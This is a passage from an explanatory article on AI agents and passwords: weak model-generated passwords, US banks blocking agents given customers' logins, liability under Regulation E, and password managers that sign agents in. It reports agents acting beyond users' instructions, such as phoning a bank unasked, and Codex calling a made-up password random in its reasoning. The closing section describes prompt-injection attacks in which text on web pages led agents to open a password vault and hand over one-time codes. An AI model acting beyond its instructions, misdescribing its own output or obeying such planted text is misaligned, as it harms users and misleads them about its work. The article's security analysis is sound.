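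Language models fall between these two. When some options are more likely than others, each option with probability *p* contributes *p* × log₂(1/*p*) bits, and the entropy is the sum. In Irregular's sample, 52% of Claude's passwords began with "G", which contributes 0.49 bits. The first character had 2.08 bits of entropy in total, compared with 6.13 for a character chosen at random. Adding up all the positions gave about 27 bits, compared with 98 for a random password.

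Irregular could read the probabilities that GPT-5.2 assigned to the most likely characters. From these, it estimated that a 20-character password had 20 bits of entropy, when it should have had over 120. At a million guesses a second, an attacker could try every possibility in about one second for a password with 20 bits, and in a little over two minutes for one with 27.

The estimate for Claude is probably too generous because it treats each character position separately, while a model that has started one of its common passwords tends to finish it. A thief who tried the most common password first would have been right 18 times out of 50. Slow hashing and a limit on wrong guesses do little to protect a password that is guessed on the first try, although the thief would have to know or guess which model generated it. Irregular also tested Claude through a developer service, without the consumer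 app's background instructions, so the app's passwords may differ somewhat.

An earlier academic test, *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* (2025), also found that each model had its own patterns. It attributed the weak results of three older models to repetition.

### Getting the model to use a generator

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, did not solve the problem in Irregular's test. At the maximum Claude allows, the model still produced its most common password twice in ten attempts.

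A reader of Schneier's blog suggested a better fix, which is for language models to learn to call the computer's random generator when they need a password. The reader noted that models used to be bad at arithmetic too. Coding agents can already call the generator with a one-line command, but Irregular found that they didn't do it consistently. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, usually used a generator when asked to "generate" a password but made one up when asked to "suggest" one. OpenAI's Codex sometimes made up a password and described it in its reasoning as random. These results are for models from early 2026, and later ones may be more reliable.

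A developer may not know that the agent has created a password. Some agents often generated a properly random password when asked for a "secure" database server, but could make one up when the request left out that word. Irregular searched the public code site GitHub for password fragments typical of Claude and Gemini and found dozens of matches, including in test code and setup instructions.

When Irregular had ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, register a new user on the discussion site Hacker News, the agent also filled in a password that the model had made up. Irregular wants agent makers to prevent this in the software itself, with written instructions to the agent as a secondary measure. Until they do, a user who has an agent open an account is safer if a password manager generates the password.

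## Bank customers who give agents their passwords

The quickest way to get an agent into an account is to give it the password, and in the autumn of 2026 large US banks found that some of their customers had done so. The banks blocked agents and rewrote their contracts so that customers bear the losses. They allow a safer kind of connection for software that only reads balances and transactions. But the largest banks have little to offer a customer who wants an agent to pay her bills, so she can either share her password against the bank's rules or pay them herself.

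### The reports of October 2026

Several companies released personal agents that autumn, including Meta's Muse, which can operate websites in a browser. JPMorgan Chase objected early, when its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on a 13 October call that the bank would not let in "just any outside agents" because they were too risky for clients and the bank, as CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports. On the same call, he said, "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*.

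Three days later, Citigroup said that outside agents may not log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms. The same day, Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said his firm was already blocking them. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) lists Bank of America among the institutions that took this position within the week.

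On 22 October, Axios reported that major banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts. In many cases, the customers had let them in by sharing their logins. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that banks were blocking such agents. Morgan Stanley had also begun to block them. Wells Fargo instead lets customers use agents at their own risk and reserves the right to cut an agent off, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

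### What the banks saw

The password sharing is well established. Madison Mills, who covers AI for Axios, told CBS News that in many cases customers had given a username or password to an agent the bank hadn't vetted, which broke the bank's terms. Public statements from several banks are consistent with this.

Axios also reported, citing unnamed sources, that some agents had acted beyond their users' instructions and that some had contacted bank call centres. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that the Reuters report did not confirm the first claim. Mills spoke only of evidence that "appeared to look like" unauthorised actions. One example was an agent that phoned a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder.

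The agent may still have been working on its task. A customer who asks an agent to get a fee refunded may not expect it to phone anyone, but a call is a reasonable way to pursue a refund. The marketing professor Kacy Kim told Wired, "Consumers approve goals, not every click," a remark that Realtid's *Bankerna* gives in Swedish. To the bank, an agent that interprets its instructions broadly could look much the same as one that ignores them.

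Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* says there were no confirmed losses, and Axios did not say how many accounts were involved. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This doesn't contradict the report that Morgan Stanley was blocking agents, since a bank can block them as a precaution.

Schwab has given the only figures. Wurster said the firm was blocking the major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. National Law Review takes this to mean 10 to 20 times a week, while PYMNTS writes of dozens. Either number is tiny for a brokerage with millions of clients. In Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps*, Wurster says he gets a daily report on blocked agents and "it's not many". He thinks people aren't using agents that way in their financial lives. His count leaves out any agent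 that Schwab failed to recognise.

David Sacks, whom CBS News describes as the White House AI czar, wrote that most of the activity in the Axios story appeared to be customers sharing credentials with agents so that the agents could act for them. He added that this might violate bank terms that require humans to log in themselves, but that it was "in no way" a cyberattack. A banking industry source told Reuters that if the account holder shared the login voluntarily, the bank can't automatically call the activity unauthorised.

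Sacks is right about most of what Axios described. His distinction is harder for a bank to apply, because it depends on what the customer told her agent, and the bank wasn't part of that conversation. (Whether an agent with the user's permission but not the website's breaks US anti-hacking law is a separate question, which Amazon has taken to court.)

### Whether a bank can recognise an agent

Banks can block only the agents they notice, and an agent that logs in with a customer's password doesn't stand out in the bank's records because it is impersonating her. According to National Law Review, such logins defeat multi-factor authentication by design. If the customer gives the agent a code from her phone, the code is evidence only that she cooperated, not that she was the one logging in.

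The industry source who spoke to Reuters said that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents with shared logins. But a senior bank official told Axios, according to Mother Jones, that banks have trouble telling one agent from another, or an agent that a customer has authorised from one that has gone rogue. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that executives at some large banks consider it difficult to impossible to spot agents making card purchases and shut them off.

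The bank is left with indirect evidence, such as how the pointer moves or what kind of network the connection comes from. Plaid, a company that carries financial data between banks and apps, released a detection tool in November that combines thousands of such signals. The Paypers' *Plaid launches Agent Detection for AI agents* reports that in side-by-side tests on live traffic, the tool identified 2.3 times more agent sessions than competing products. If so, the competitors missed more than half of the sessions that Plaid caught. The comparison comes from Plaid, which sells the tool, but it suggests that blocked attempts are a poor measure of how many customers share their passwords.

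Meta is working on a more direct solution, a protocol called Poppy that would signal to a company when a personal agent is acting for one of its customers. The agent would then be closer to the customer's delegate than to an impersonator. But the protocol relies on agents identifying themselves, and an agent has a reason not to if it expects the bank to refuse it access.

### Budgeting apps had the same problem

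Banks faced a similar situation with budgeting apps, which needed to see customers' transactions when many banks had no interface for outside software. The app, or an aggregator that served many apps, asked for the customer's bank password, stored it and logged in as the customer. It then copied the balances and transactions from the bank's web pages, a method called screen scraping. Customers no longer had to type figures into a spreadsheet, but another company now held a password that it could also use to move their money.

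Open banking replaced much of this password sharing with access tokens. The customer logs in on the bank's own page, and the aggregator receives a token that covers only the data she agreed to share.

Muse can use this kind of connection. A customer who wants advice on her spending links her bank account through Plaid, and the assistant can then read her transactions but not make any. The Paypers says that she doesn't share her bank credentials with the app, and that the data come through interfaces the bank has approved. But Mother Jones reports that many users give Plaid itself their bank login, while others go through the bank's portal. It also says the arrangement goes against most banks' guidelines. That seems true only when customers give Plaid their login, since Chase and Citigroup both say they support read-only sharing through open-banking providers.

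Muse can also open the bank's website in a browser. If the customer gives it her login there, it can send money too. The banks are trying to stop this, but a customer who has used both methods may not see why the bank welcomes one and forbids the other.

The move away from shared passwords involved a long dispute over who controls the data and who pays for access. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* describes banks setting up their own data-sharing channels while lobbying and suing over regulation. In 2025, JPMorganChase and Plaid announced a renewed agreement that includes a "pricing structure" for customers' data, but did not publish the prices.

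Federal rules haven't settled the matter. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule, usually called Section 1033 after the part of the law it carries out. It required banks to make account data available to customers and their authorised third parties through an interface for software, and barred them from charging for it. Bank trade groups sued the same day. A federal court in Kentucky stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule, and the largest banks' compliance date of 1 April 2026 passed without effect. According to National Law Review, the bureau has since reopened the whole subject and sent a proposed revision to the White House for review in August 2026. The publication described the final rule as still unpublished after the October announcements.

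Two of the questions in the revision are whether banks may charge fees and who counts as a customer's authorised representative. The definition of a representative could decide whether an agent has any right to the customer's data. Even the original rule wouldn't have required a bank to let an agent pay a bill, because it covered only access to data.

### The easy path and the secure one

A customer who only wants an app to tell her whether she spends too much on restaurants can log in once at the bank and agree to share her data. This is safer than giving the app her password and hardly more trouble. Chase recently began asking customers how long the sharing should last. *Chase Consent Duration Changes*, a notice from the financial planning service Empower, lists the choices as six months, one year or "Always". Someone who dislikes repeating security steps will probably choose "Always",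 which leaves the connection open long after she has stopped using the app.

If she gives the agent her password, she can hand over bill paying in one message, apart from any code the bank sends. The password is then in the chat, and perhaps on the AI company's servers. Nobody has to check a payment before it goes out unless the agent or the bank asks, and a mistake can cost her whatever is in the account. The approved connection at Chase avoids these risks, but it can't pay bills, and the bank has given no date for letting agents do so.

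Fisher and Galluzzo at NIST write that, for consumers, the "secure path" will also need to be the "easy path", or people will go on sharing credentials. The largest banks mostly lack a secure path for payments, so customers may share their passwords despite the rule against it, as some office staff did in Adams and Sasse's study.

Sacks wants banks to give agents an authorised way to connect. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) quotes his post at greater length. In it he cites American Express, which has an authorised connection in Muse that users can grant, limit and revoke. He calls read-only access "a sensible interim step" and puts full access with the user's credentials in a different risk category. Banks could agree with all this but disagree with him about how long the interim step should last.

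Banks also have a financial reason to take their time. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move household savings out of checking accounts that pay about 0.1% and into alternatives that pay between 3.3% and 5%. Few people move their savings every time a better rate appears, but an agent could do it for them. On $10,000, the customer would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. Banks lend out these cheap deposits, and National Law Review cites an estimate that the shift could cost them $47 billion a year.

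With read-only access, an agent can tell a customer about a better rate but has to leave the transfer to her. This protects her from a mistaken transfer, and it also benefits the bank, which keeps her money if she never gets around to moving it. According to PYMNTS, JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving idle cash, called Smart Cash. None of this shows that the security concerns are a pretext, since an agent with a full login is dangerous whatever the bank's motives. But customers might be right to doubt that a bank will hurry to make agent payments easy.

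### Contracts that move the loss to the customer

Banks have responded to agents through their terms of service as well as by blocking them. Dimon said on the October call that people who use outside agents should understand that "there's a liability transfer".

JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), in the version of 18 March, has a section on AI agents. A customer who lets an agent use her login accepts that the bank will treat the agent's actions "as if they were taken by you personally". She must monitor the agent, and she is responsible if it misinterprets her or exceeds the authority she gave it. The bank says it won't automatically screen the agent's transactions to check that they are appropriate.

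An October update went further and prohibited third parties, including data aggregators, from using customers' logins at all. Durva More reports in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* that it took effect on 27 October, but National Law Review gives the date as 1 January 2027.

Other banks followed in November. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citigroup, PNC and Citizens made customers responsible for what their agents do. Citigroup's change doesn't apply to its own AI tools. Ally Bank warned customers by email that AI services could misunderstand instructions and cause significant losses, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

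Wells Fargo's terms, in force since 24 November, attracted the most attention. The customer must withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep proof that she did so, and show it to the bank on request. Chase had already told customers in its March agreement to "retain and produce" their timely revocation of consent, although the trade paper American Banker, cited by Realtid, described Wells Fargo as apparently the first bank to tie liability to this kind of proof. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked American Banker what would happen if a customer could prove that she had told the agent to stop but it carried on.

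In principle, a customer who has to cover a loss herself has more reason to be careful than one whose bank refunds every theft, but only if she knows about the change. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that no action is needed and that continuing to use the service counts as agreement. Chase's clause had been in place for seven months when Axios named the bank among those dealing with agents in customers' accounts. An on-screen warning when a customer enables an agent, as National Law Review recommends, would probably reach more people.

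### A mistaken transfer under Regulation E

A contract can't settle the question alone, because federal law limits what a bank may charge to a consumer. The main rule is Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts. Suppose a customer gives an agent her bank login and asks it to pay her $900 rent. The agent picks the wrong saved payee and sends the money to a former landlord, who keeps it.

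She will want to call this an unauthorised transfer, since the bank would then have to bear most or all of the loss. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that brings her no benefit. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if she furnished the person who made it with the "access device", which can be a code as well as a card, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

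Under the official commentary on the rule, a consumer is fully liable when someone such as a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave them. If the same reasoning applies to an agent, the customer loses the whole $900, and would have lost it even before any bank changed its terms.

Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue* describes a grey area here, because the exception refers to a "person" and an AI agent may not be one. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so software alone doesn't seem to qualify. But this probably doesn't help the customer much. If the company that runs the agent is the person who received her login, the exception applies. If no other person was involved, perhaps because the agent runs on her own laptop, then nobody "other than the consumer" initiated the transfer, so it doesn't meet the definition of an unauthorised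 transfer. A court could find some middle ground, but on a plain reading she pays in both cases.

Small changes to the facts can reverse the result.

- **She had already told the bank to stop accepting the agent's transfers.** The exception no longer applies, and the bank would normally have to refund the $900. Telling only the agent, or the company behind it, isn't enough under the rule. This answers part of Duffus's question, because a customer who has notified the bank doesn't depend on the agent obeying her.
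- **A thief stole her login from the AI company and sent the money himself.** She gave the login to the company and never to the thief, so the transfer looks unauthorised. Her share should be at most $50 if she reports it within two business days of learning of the theft.
- **The "agent" was a fake that a fraudster had set up to collect passwords.** The commentary treats a login obtained by fraud as one that the consumer did not furnish, so she should have the same protection.
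- **The agent moved $5,000 to a savings account in her own name without being asked.** She still has the money and may be earning more on it, so it is hard to say that she received no benefit. Any fee or bounced payment that results may be hers to deal with.

The new contracts look weakest when a thief takes the money. Citigroup's terms leave the customer with the loss even if the AI tool leaks her credentials or someone hacks it, according to TechCrunch, as relayed by Realtid. But the law behind Regulation E forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it, and under the regulation's commentary a customer's carelessness can't increase her liability. A clause that makes her bear the loss from a stranger's theft may therefore be unenforceable. Many customers won't know that, and some will presumably read the terms and give up on a claim they could have won.

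Prompt injection falls somewhere between the mistake and the theft. If a fraudster's text on a web page causes a genuine agent to send the fraudster $900, the bank can argue that the customer gave her login to the agent that made the transfer. She can reply that the fraudster, not the agent, initiated it. Regulation E predates agents, and its text doesn't make clear whether the bank or the customer is right. According to National Law Review, regulators have indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying for transactions made by software.

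These protections cover consumers, so a small business that gives an agent the login to its company account can't rely on Regulation E and depends more on the terms of its contract.

### Banks that let agents pay

Some institutions are trying to give agents an approved way to move money. Smaller banks have begun giving agents access to accounts (Yang, *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*), so a customer's choice of bank now affects what her agent can do. Bank of America is working with AI companies on a system in which a human authorises any money leaving an account. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, described the plan on 14 October, and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* adds that the bank is also drawing up rules on who would be liable. Plaid is developing a connection through which consumers could approve specific actions.

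The brokerage Robinhood instead limits how much money an agent can lose. It offers separate accounts for agents, with their own funds, spending limits and a switch that shuts the agent off, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The customer still carries the risk, but only for the money she has put in that account. She could get some of the same protection at an ordinary bank by opening a second account with a small balance, as long as the agent's login doesn't also give access to the first.

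Banks also disagree about cards. JPMorgan has been blocking agents that shop with card details a customer has given them, while cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup work with agents if the customer allows it. *Roboții AI încep să facă plăți cu cardul* (Arvinte, 2026) describes a method from the payments company Stripe that avoids handing over the customer's card number. Stripe issues a virtual card that works once, for the exact price of the purchase, and charges the customer's real card. A thief who copied the virtual card's number after the purchase couldn't use it. The method doesn't help if the agent buys from a fake shop, which payments executives say they have already seen. Merchants dislike it because virtual cards can lead to higher fees and complicate returns.

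## Password managers that sign in for the agent

A user can get an agent past a login page without putting her password in the conversation. She can type it into the page herself while the agent waits, or have a password manager fill it in where the AI model can't read it. If she types it, the task stops at each login until she comes back. With a password manager, she usually just checks a prompt and touches a fingerprint reader. The password manager 1Password now offers this for several well-known agents. With either method, once the login succeeds, the agent can do almost anything in the account that she can.

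### Taking over at the login page

ChatGPT agent, the successor to OpenAI's Operator, stops at login pages and asks the user to take over the browser, sign in and then hand it back. The agent takes no screenshots while the user types, according to a developer's guide, *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords*.

With takeover, the user looks at the page, decides whether it is the real site, and enters the password and any code, just as in an ordinary login. She can also use a passkey, because she is there to touch the sensor, though this may not work if the agent's browser runs on a remote server and the passkey is on her laptop. With a remote browser, what she types also passes through the AI company's computers, even if none of it reaches the model.

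The main drawback of signing in by hand is that the agent has to wait at the login page if the user is away. TechRadar's *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you* points out that this disrupts the task and defeats the purpose of giving it to an agent. According to SiliconANGLE's *1Password brings secure credential access to Anthropic’s Claude* (2026), the only common alternative was to paste the password into the agent's input.

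Many users seem to have done that. In *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, Wang (2025) writes that people often give an agent their credentials so that it won't stop partway through a task. Wang is 1Password's chief technology officer and was announcing a fix, so she had a reason to stress the problem. But the banks found the same behaviour among their customers a year later.

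### Why filling in the form isn't enough

Password managers have filled in forms for people for years, but doing this for an agent is difficult because the model is reading the page at the same time. *AgentTell* (2026), a study of how browser agents leak information, describes an agent framework that repeats the model's notes from earlier steps in every new input. Something the model read once can therefore stay in its input for the rest of the task.

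Password boxes normally show dots, but software that reads the page's underlying structure may be able to get the password. Boxes for one-time codes usually show the digits.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, recommends that agents request secrets from a vault when needed and never treat them as normal text. Another survey, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), found in March that agent systems still had no standard way to handle secrets and relied on improvised methods.

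### How 1Password signs Claude in

In July 2026, 1Password released an integration with Anthropic's Claude for Mac users. *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) gives the example of a user whose credits for the audiobook shop Audible are about to expire. She asks Claude to choose a title from her wish list, and Claude reaches Audible's login page. 1Password's security document explains how the sign-in works.

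Before the first task, the user has to pair 1Password and Claude. 1Password checks Claude's code signature, a cryptographic mark that lets the operating system confirm who published a program and whether anyone has altered it since. The signature must be valid, appear on 1Password's list of partner programs and belong to Anthropic's verified Apple developer team. A malicious program that calls itself Claude would fail this check. The user then confirms the pairing with a fingerprint or the 1Password account password.

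1Password also issues new cryptographic keys for each agent session, and Claude must prove with every request that it holds them. Browser extensions can send messages to one another, so without the keys, any extension the user had installed could try to request a login from 1Password. A login released to one session is invisible to the others.

At Audible's login page, Claude tells 1Password which site it wants to sign in to and can add a short reason. 1Password treats both as claims that may be false. It uses them only to search for matching logins and shows them to the user as plain text, so a request can't display a fake button or look like a message from 1Password. A false reason could still persuade the user.

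The prompt appears in 1Password's desktop app, outside the web page that Claude is operating. The user can approve the suggested login, pick a different one, add others or refuse. They confirm their choice with a fingerprint, according to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*. As with a passkey, the agent can't provide the fingerprint itself.

The desktop app then sends the login to 1Password's browser extension over an encrypted channel. The app and the extension verify each other, and the program that relays their messages can't read or alter them. None of this traffic leaves the Mac. The extension keeps the login encrypted in memory and never writes it to disk. It destroys its copy when Claude signals that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first.

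While 1Password fills in the form, Claude stops reading the page. 1Password enters the username, password and one-time code, submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it didn't, 1Password clears the fields before Claude resumes reading, because the page might still contain the password.

The one-time code comes from the same vault as the password if the user has stored the code's secret key there, so one touch supplies both. Cohen and Culea present this as a benefit for a small business owner, who can get a revenue summary from the payments company Stripe without dealing with the second login step. But a thief who got into the vault would also have both the password and the code. 1Password can't produce a code that a site sends by text message, so the user still has to supply that one.

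### Matching the site

1Password fills in a login only on a page that matches a website saved with that login. Passkeys have this protection built in, but typed passwords lack it. *LoginTrap* (2026), a paper on attacks against web agents, describes the login form as a security boundary that is harder to enforce when software enters the credentials. It cites earlier research in which password managers' automatic filling exposed passwords without any action by the user, and other work in which browsers put form data into hidden fields. 1Password avoids the least guarded kind of automatic filling because it waits for approval and then checks the address.

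The user can undo this protection herself. If the right login doesn't appear, 1Password's setup guide advises users to check that the saved website exactly matches the sign-in page's address, and to update it if it doesn't. This is sensible on a genuine site, since companies do move their login pages, but on a fake one she would be adding the impostor's address to her vault, and 1Password would then fill in the password there. When a familiar login doesn't appear, it's safer to open the site separately and compare the addresses before editing anything.

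Site matching also doesn't help if attackers have altered the genuine page. 1Password acknowledges that the site, and any script running on it, can read what the form contains. The same is true when a person types the password.

### What Claude can see and operate

For each login the user has approved, Claude receives the title, the username or email address, and the saved websites, which is enough to tell a personal account from a work account. 1Password's own document lists usernames among the things Claude receives, although Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* reports that usernames are hidden from agents too. After 1Password fills in a login, Claude learns only whether the fill succeeded.

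An agent that controls a browser might also try to operate the password manager by clicking a suggestion that 1Password displays beside a login box. To prevent this, 1Password has added Agentic Mode, which removes the extension's suggestions and notifications from a page while an agent controls the tab. The mode turns on even for people who have never connected Claude to 1Password. Researchers showed a related danger with a vault in Perplexity's Comet browser.

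The lock also inconveniences the user. According to the security document, it covers only the agent's tab, but the setup guide says users must close Claude's group of tabs before they can fill in logins on other sites. Someone who wants to check her email while Claude shops may have to type her password herself or stop Claude.

### After the login succeeds

1Password names four risks that it accepts. Malicious software already running on the Mac could interfere with the protections. A compromised Claude app could request logins, although the user would still have to approve them. 1Password cannot control what the website does with a password after receiving it. Most importantly, it cannot control what the agent does in the account after signing in, which depends on the agent maker's safeguards.

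So keeping the password from the model does little to prevent mistakes. Claude can still spend the Audible credit on the wrong book. Engadget gives the more expensive example of a holiday that the user can't cancel. 1Password for Claude doesn't fill in payment cards yet, though The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* reports that the company plans to add them. This offers limited protection, because many shops keep a card on file, so a signed-in agent can order without entering one.

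The time limits also apply only to the login that 1Password releases, not to the browser session that follows. Anthropic writes that access "ends when the task is complete", but the browser keeps the site's cookie, and the site may accept it for days. If Claude opens Audible again the next day, the account may still be signed in. 1Password then has no login page to fill in, so it doesn't ask for approval. A user who wants to be asked each time has to log out after each task or tell Claude to.

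*How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords* recommends giving Claude a separate browser profile that starts with no accounts signed in. This keeps the agent away from the user's everyday sessions, though the new profile will gradually collect open sessions too.

Hiding the password from the agent still prevents some serious harm. The password can't appear in a saved conversation, and someone who steals the agent's logs can't use it months later. Hiding it also limits the damage when a user has reused a password, because the agent can sign in only to the site she approved. Her email account is an exception, since the agent could use password-reset links sent there to get into her other accounts.

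The approval prompt also comes before the agent has found anything to buy. The user sees which account Claude would sign in to, but not what it would do there. Descope's Envoy lets a website ask the customer to approve the purchase itself. In the example in Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026), an agent finds a flight overnight and holds the fare, and in the morning the customer sees the airline, times and total on her phone. Approving a specific purchase is much more useful than approving a sign-in, but it is possible only on sites that have adopted such a system.

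1Password works on sites that have done nothing to prepare for agents, but the agent is still impersonating the user, even though it doesn't know the password.

### The wider release in October

On 22 October, 1Password (2026) announced 1Password for Agents, which extends the method to other companies' agents. The first integrations, with Meta's Muse and SpaceXSI's Grok Bot, were due over the following days. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and dots, Anthropic's Claude Duet and an assistant called Townie were to follow later. 1Password named nine further partners, including Perplexity and the browser agent Browser Use. Biometric Update reported in *AI agent security adoption helps push 1Password past $500M ARR* that some integrations were working by November and others were still in development.

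Individual and family customers pay nothing extra, but TechRadar notes that accounts hosted on the company's European and Canadian domains don't qualify. The main convenience for people with several agents may be that each password stays in one place. Mynavi News' *1Password、AIにパスワードを渡さずログイン AIエージェント向け連携機能を発表* (2026) explains that someone who changes a password updates the vault once instead of telling every agent.

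The approval rule has become less definite, and perhaps looser. In July, 1Password promised that Claude would have no standing approvals and that each new agent session would require a new prompt. The FAQ on 1Password's page for the wider release says that how often users have to approve access "may vary by integration". Fewer prompts would be less tiresome, and people might read them more carefully. But users can't assume that Muse will ask for approval as often as Claude does, and they should check before connecting an important account.

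A site can also refuse the agent even when a password manager fills in the login. Help Net Security reports that Amazon blocked Muse in September, and Chase's ban on third parties using customers' logins seems to apply even to an agent that never saw the password. A customer who uses 1Password to sign an agent in to her bank account could therefore be breaking the bank's rules even if her password is well protected.

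### Passkeys

1Password's setup guide for Claude says passkeys are "not currently supported", and the company's page on the October release describes filling in only passwords and one-time codes. Logins through another company, such as "Sign in with Google", may not work properly with Claude either.

The usual explanation, that a passkey requires a person to make a gesture, is incomplete. It is true that if the agent pauses while the user unlocks her passkey, she has logged in herself, and the arrangement is takeover again. But 1Password already asks for a fingerprint before it fills in a password, and it also stores passkeys, so in principle one touch could approve the use of either.

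*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a research paper from November, proposes an equivalent of passkeys for agents, with keys tied to hardware. It argues that agents can't use passkeys directly and lack the protections that passkeys provide. Under the proposal, an agent would sign in with strong credentials of its own instead of the user's.

For now, people who have moved to passkeys benefit less from these products than people who have kept their passwords. If a site accepts both, a user might keep an old password, or even create one, so that her agent can sign in. Her account would then be open to the phishing that passkeys prevent.

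### Where Bitwarden and Browser Use put the secret

Bitwarden, a rival password manager, published its Agent Access SDK in March 2026 as an open protocol that other password managers could adopt. Much of the procedure resembles 1Password's. The user pairs the agent once, the agent sends an encrypted request for a single login, and the user approves or refuses it on her own device.

After she approves, 1Password fills in the web page itself, so the password never reaches the agent's software. Bitwarden instead gives the password to the agent's process as an environment variable, a named value that a running program can read. Bitwarden's method works with any program, including those that never open a browser, but the developer has to make sure that the program doesn't pass the value on to the model. *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords* reports that Bitwarden describes the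 SDK as an early test version for developers that shouldn't be relied on in production.

Browser Use, an open-source library for building browser agents, hides the password from the model behind a placeholder. The developer tells the model to type `x_pass`, for example, and the library substitutes the real password after the model has decided what to do. The developer can restrict each password to one site and stop the agent from visiting any others. The developer also needs to turn off screenshots, because an image of the filled form could show the model the password.

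The developer's script, however, contains the password in readable form unless it loads it from a vault, and it can log in at three in the morning with nobody there to approve. That makes it practical for unattended work, which 1Password's method for Claude deliberately rules out. (1Password sells a separate broker that supplies unattended programs with API keys.)

### What outsiders have checked

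1Password calls its design "zero-exposure", and most of the technical detail also comes from the company. Anthropic's help page gives the same account, but Anthropic is a partner in the product. The executives from Meta and OpenAI whom 1Password quotes in its October announcement are partners too.

An outsider could test several of the claims fairly easily, by sending Claude to a look-alike login page to see whether 1Password fills it in, or by making a genuine login fail and then searching the agent's records for the password. The promise that Claude doesn't read the page during a fill is harder to check. 1Password's document says the agent sleeps until the result arrives, but doesn't explain how 1Password would enforce this if the agent misbehaved. The promise seems to depend on Anthropic's software doing what the two companies agreed.

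An outside researcher, Guy Fischman, found a weakness in another part of the same browser extension, according to a 1Password security advisory. When automatically signing users in to 1Password's own website, the extension would send authentication details to any page on the company's domains, including marketing pages hosted on other firms' platforms. An attacker would have had to break into one of those platforms first, and 1Password says that nobody did.

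The company fixed the problem in version 8.12.21 of the extension. 1Password for Claude requires version 8.12.28 or later, so its users already have the fix. The flaw did not involve agents, but it came from a mistake about which requests the extension should trust, and filling in logins for agents means the extension has to check many more requests.

### Counting the steps for three logins

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip with an airline, a hotel and a car-hire firm, and she isn't signed in to any of them. Each site asks for a password and a code from an app. Coming back to the agent, entering a username and password, copying a code, approving a prompt and handing back the browser each count as one step for her.

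With takeover, she comes back, enters the password, copies the code and hands back the browser, which makes four steps per site and 12 in total. With filling, she comes back and approves at each site, which makes six. If she shares her passwords, she types all three into her first message, then comes back and supplies a code for each site, which makes nine. If the agent keeps the passwords, she has to supply only the codes next time.

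If the sites don't ask for codes, takeover drops to nine steps and filling stays at six. Sharing drops to three steps the first time and none after that.

| Method | With codes, first time | With codes, later | Passwords only, first time | Passwords only, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 12 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Filling by 1Password | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sharing passwords | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

These are counts of actions, not time, and touching a sensor is much quicker than typing a long password. They also leave out the setup. To use 1Password with Claude, she needs a Mac, two desktop apps, two browser extensions and a paid Claude plan, and her logins and the secret keys for her codes must already be in the vault. If a site sends its codes by text message, signing in this way takes at least one more step.

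1Password's prompt lets her add other logins, so she could approve all three accounts when Claude asks for the first. That would interrupt her once and take two steps, plus picking the extra logins, assuming Claude then uses the approved logins without asking again, as the security document seems to allow. She would be approving the hotel and car-hire logins before Claude had reached either site, although 1Password would still check the addresses.

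Filling takes half as many steps as takeover when sites ask for codes, and fewer than sharing does the first time. That should persuade people who now paste in their passwords for a single task on well-protected accounts to switch. Sharing is still easiest for a repeated task on accounts with only a password. If an agent checks the same three accounts every week and its user has to sign in every time, she would go through 312 steps a year with filling, but only three if she shared the passwords once. Sites that keep her signed in would reduce the 312, but she also wouldn't see a prompt for the logins she skips.

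## Attacks that trick an agent into giving away a login

A password manager can keep a password out of an agent's conversation, but an attacker may still be able to trick the agent into fetching it. Since 2025, security researchers have got agents to open a password vault, pass on one-time codes and type personal details into fake login pages. They did this with text that the agents read during ordinary tasks, without breaking any encryption. Newer models resist such text much better than those of a year ago, but not every time. Limits on which sites an agent can open are more dependable because they still hold after an attacker has misled the model, but in some browsers users have to turn them on.

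### A calendar invitation and an unlocked vault

Comet is a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, with an agent that works in the user's own signed-in sessions. In September 2025, Perplexity announced a partnership with 1Password meant to make logins smoother while the agent worked. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* explains how the security company's researchers used this combination against the user.

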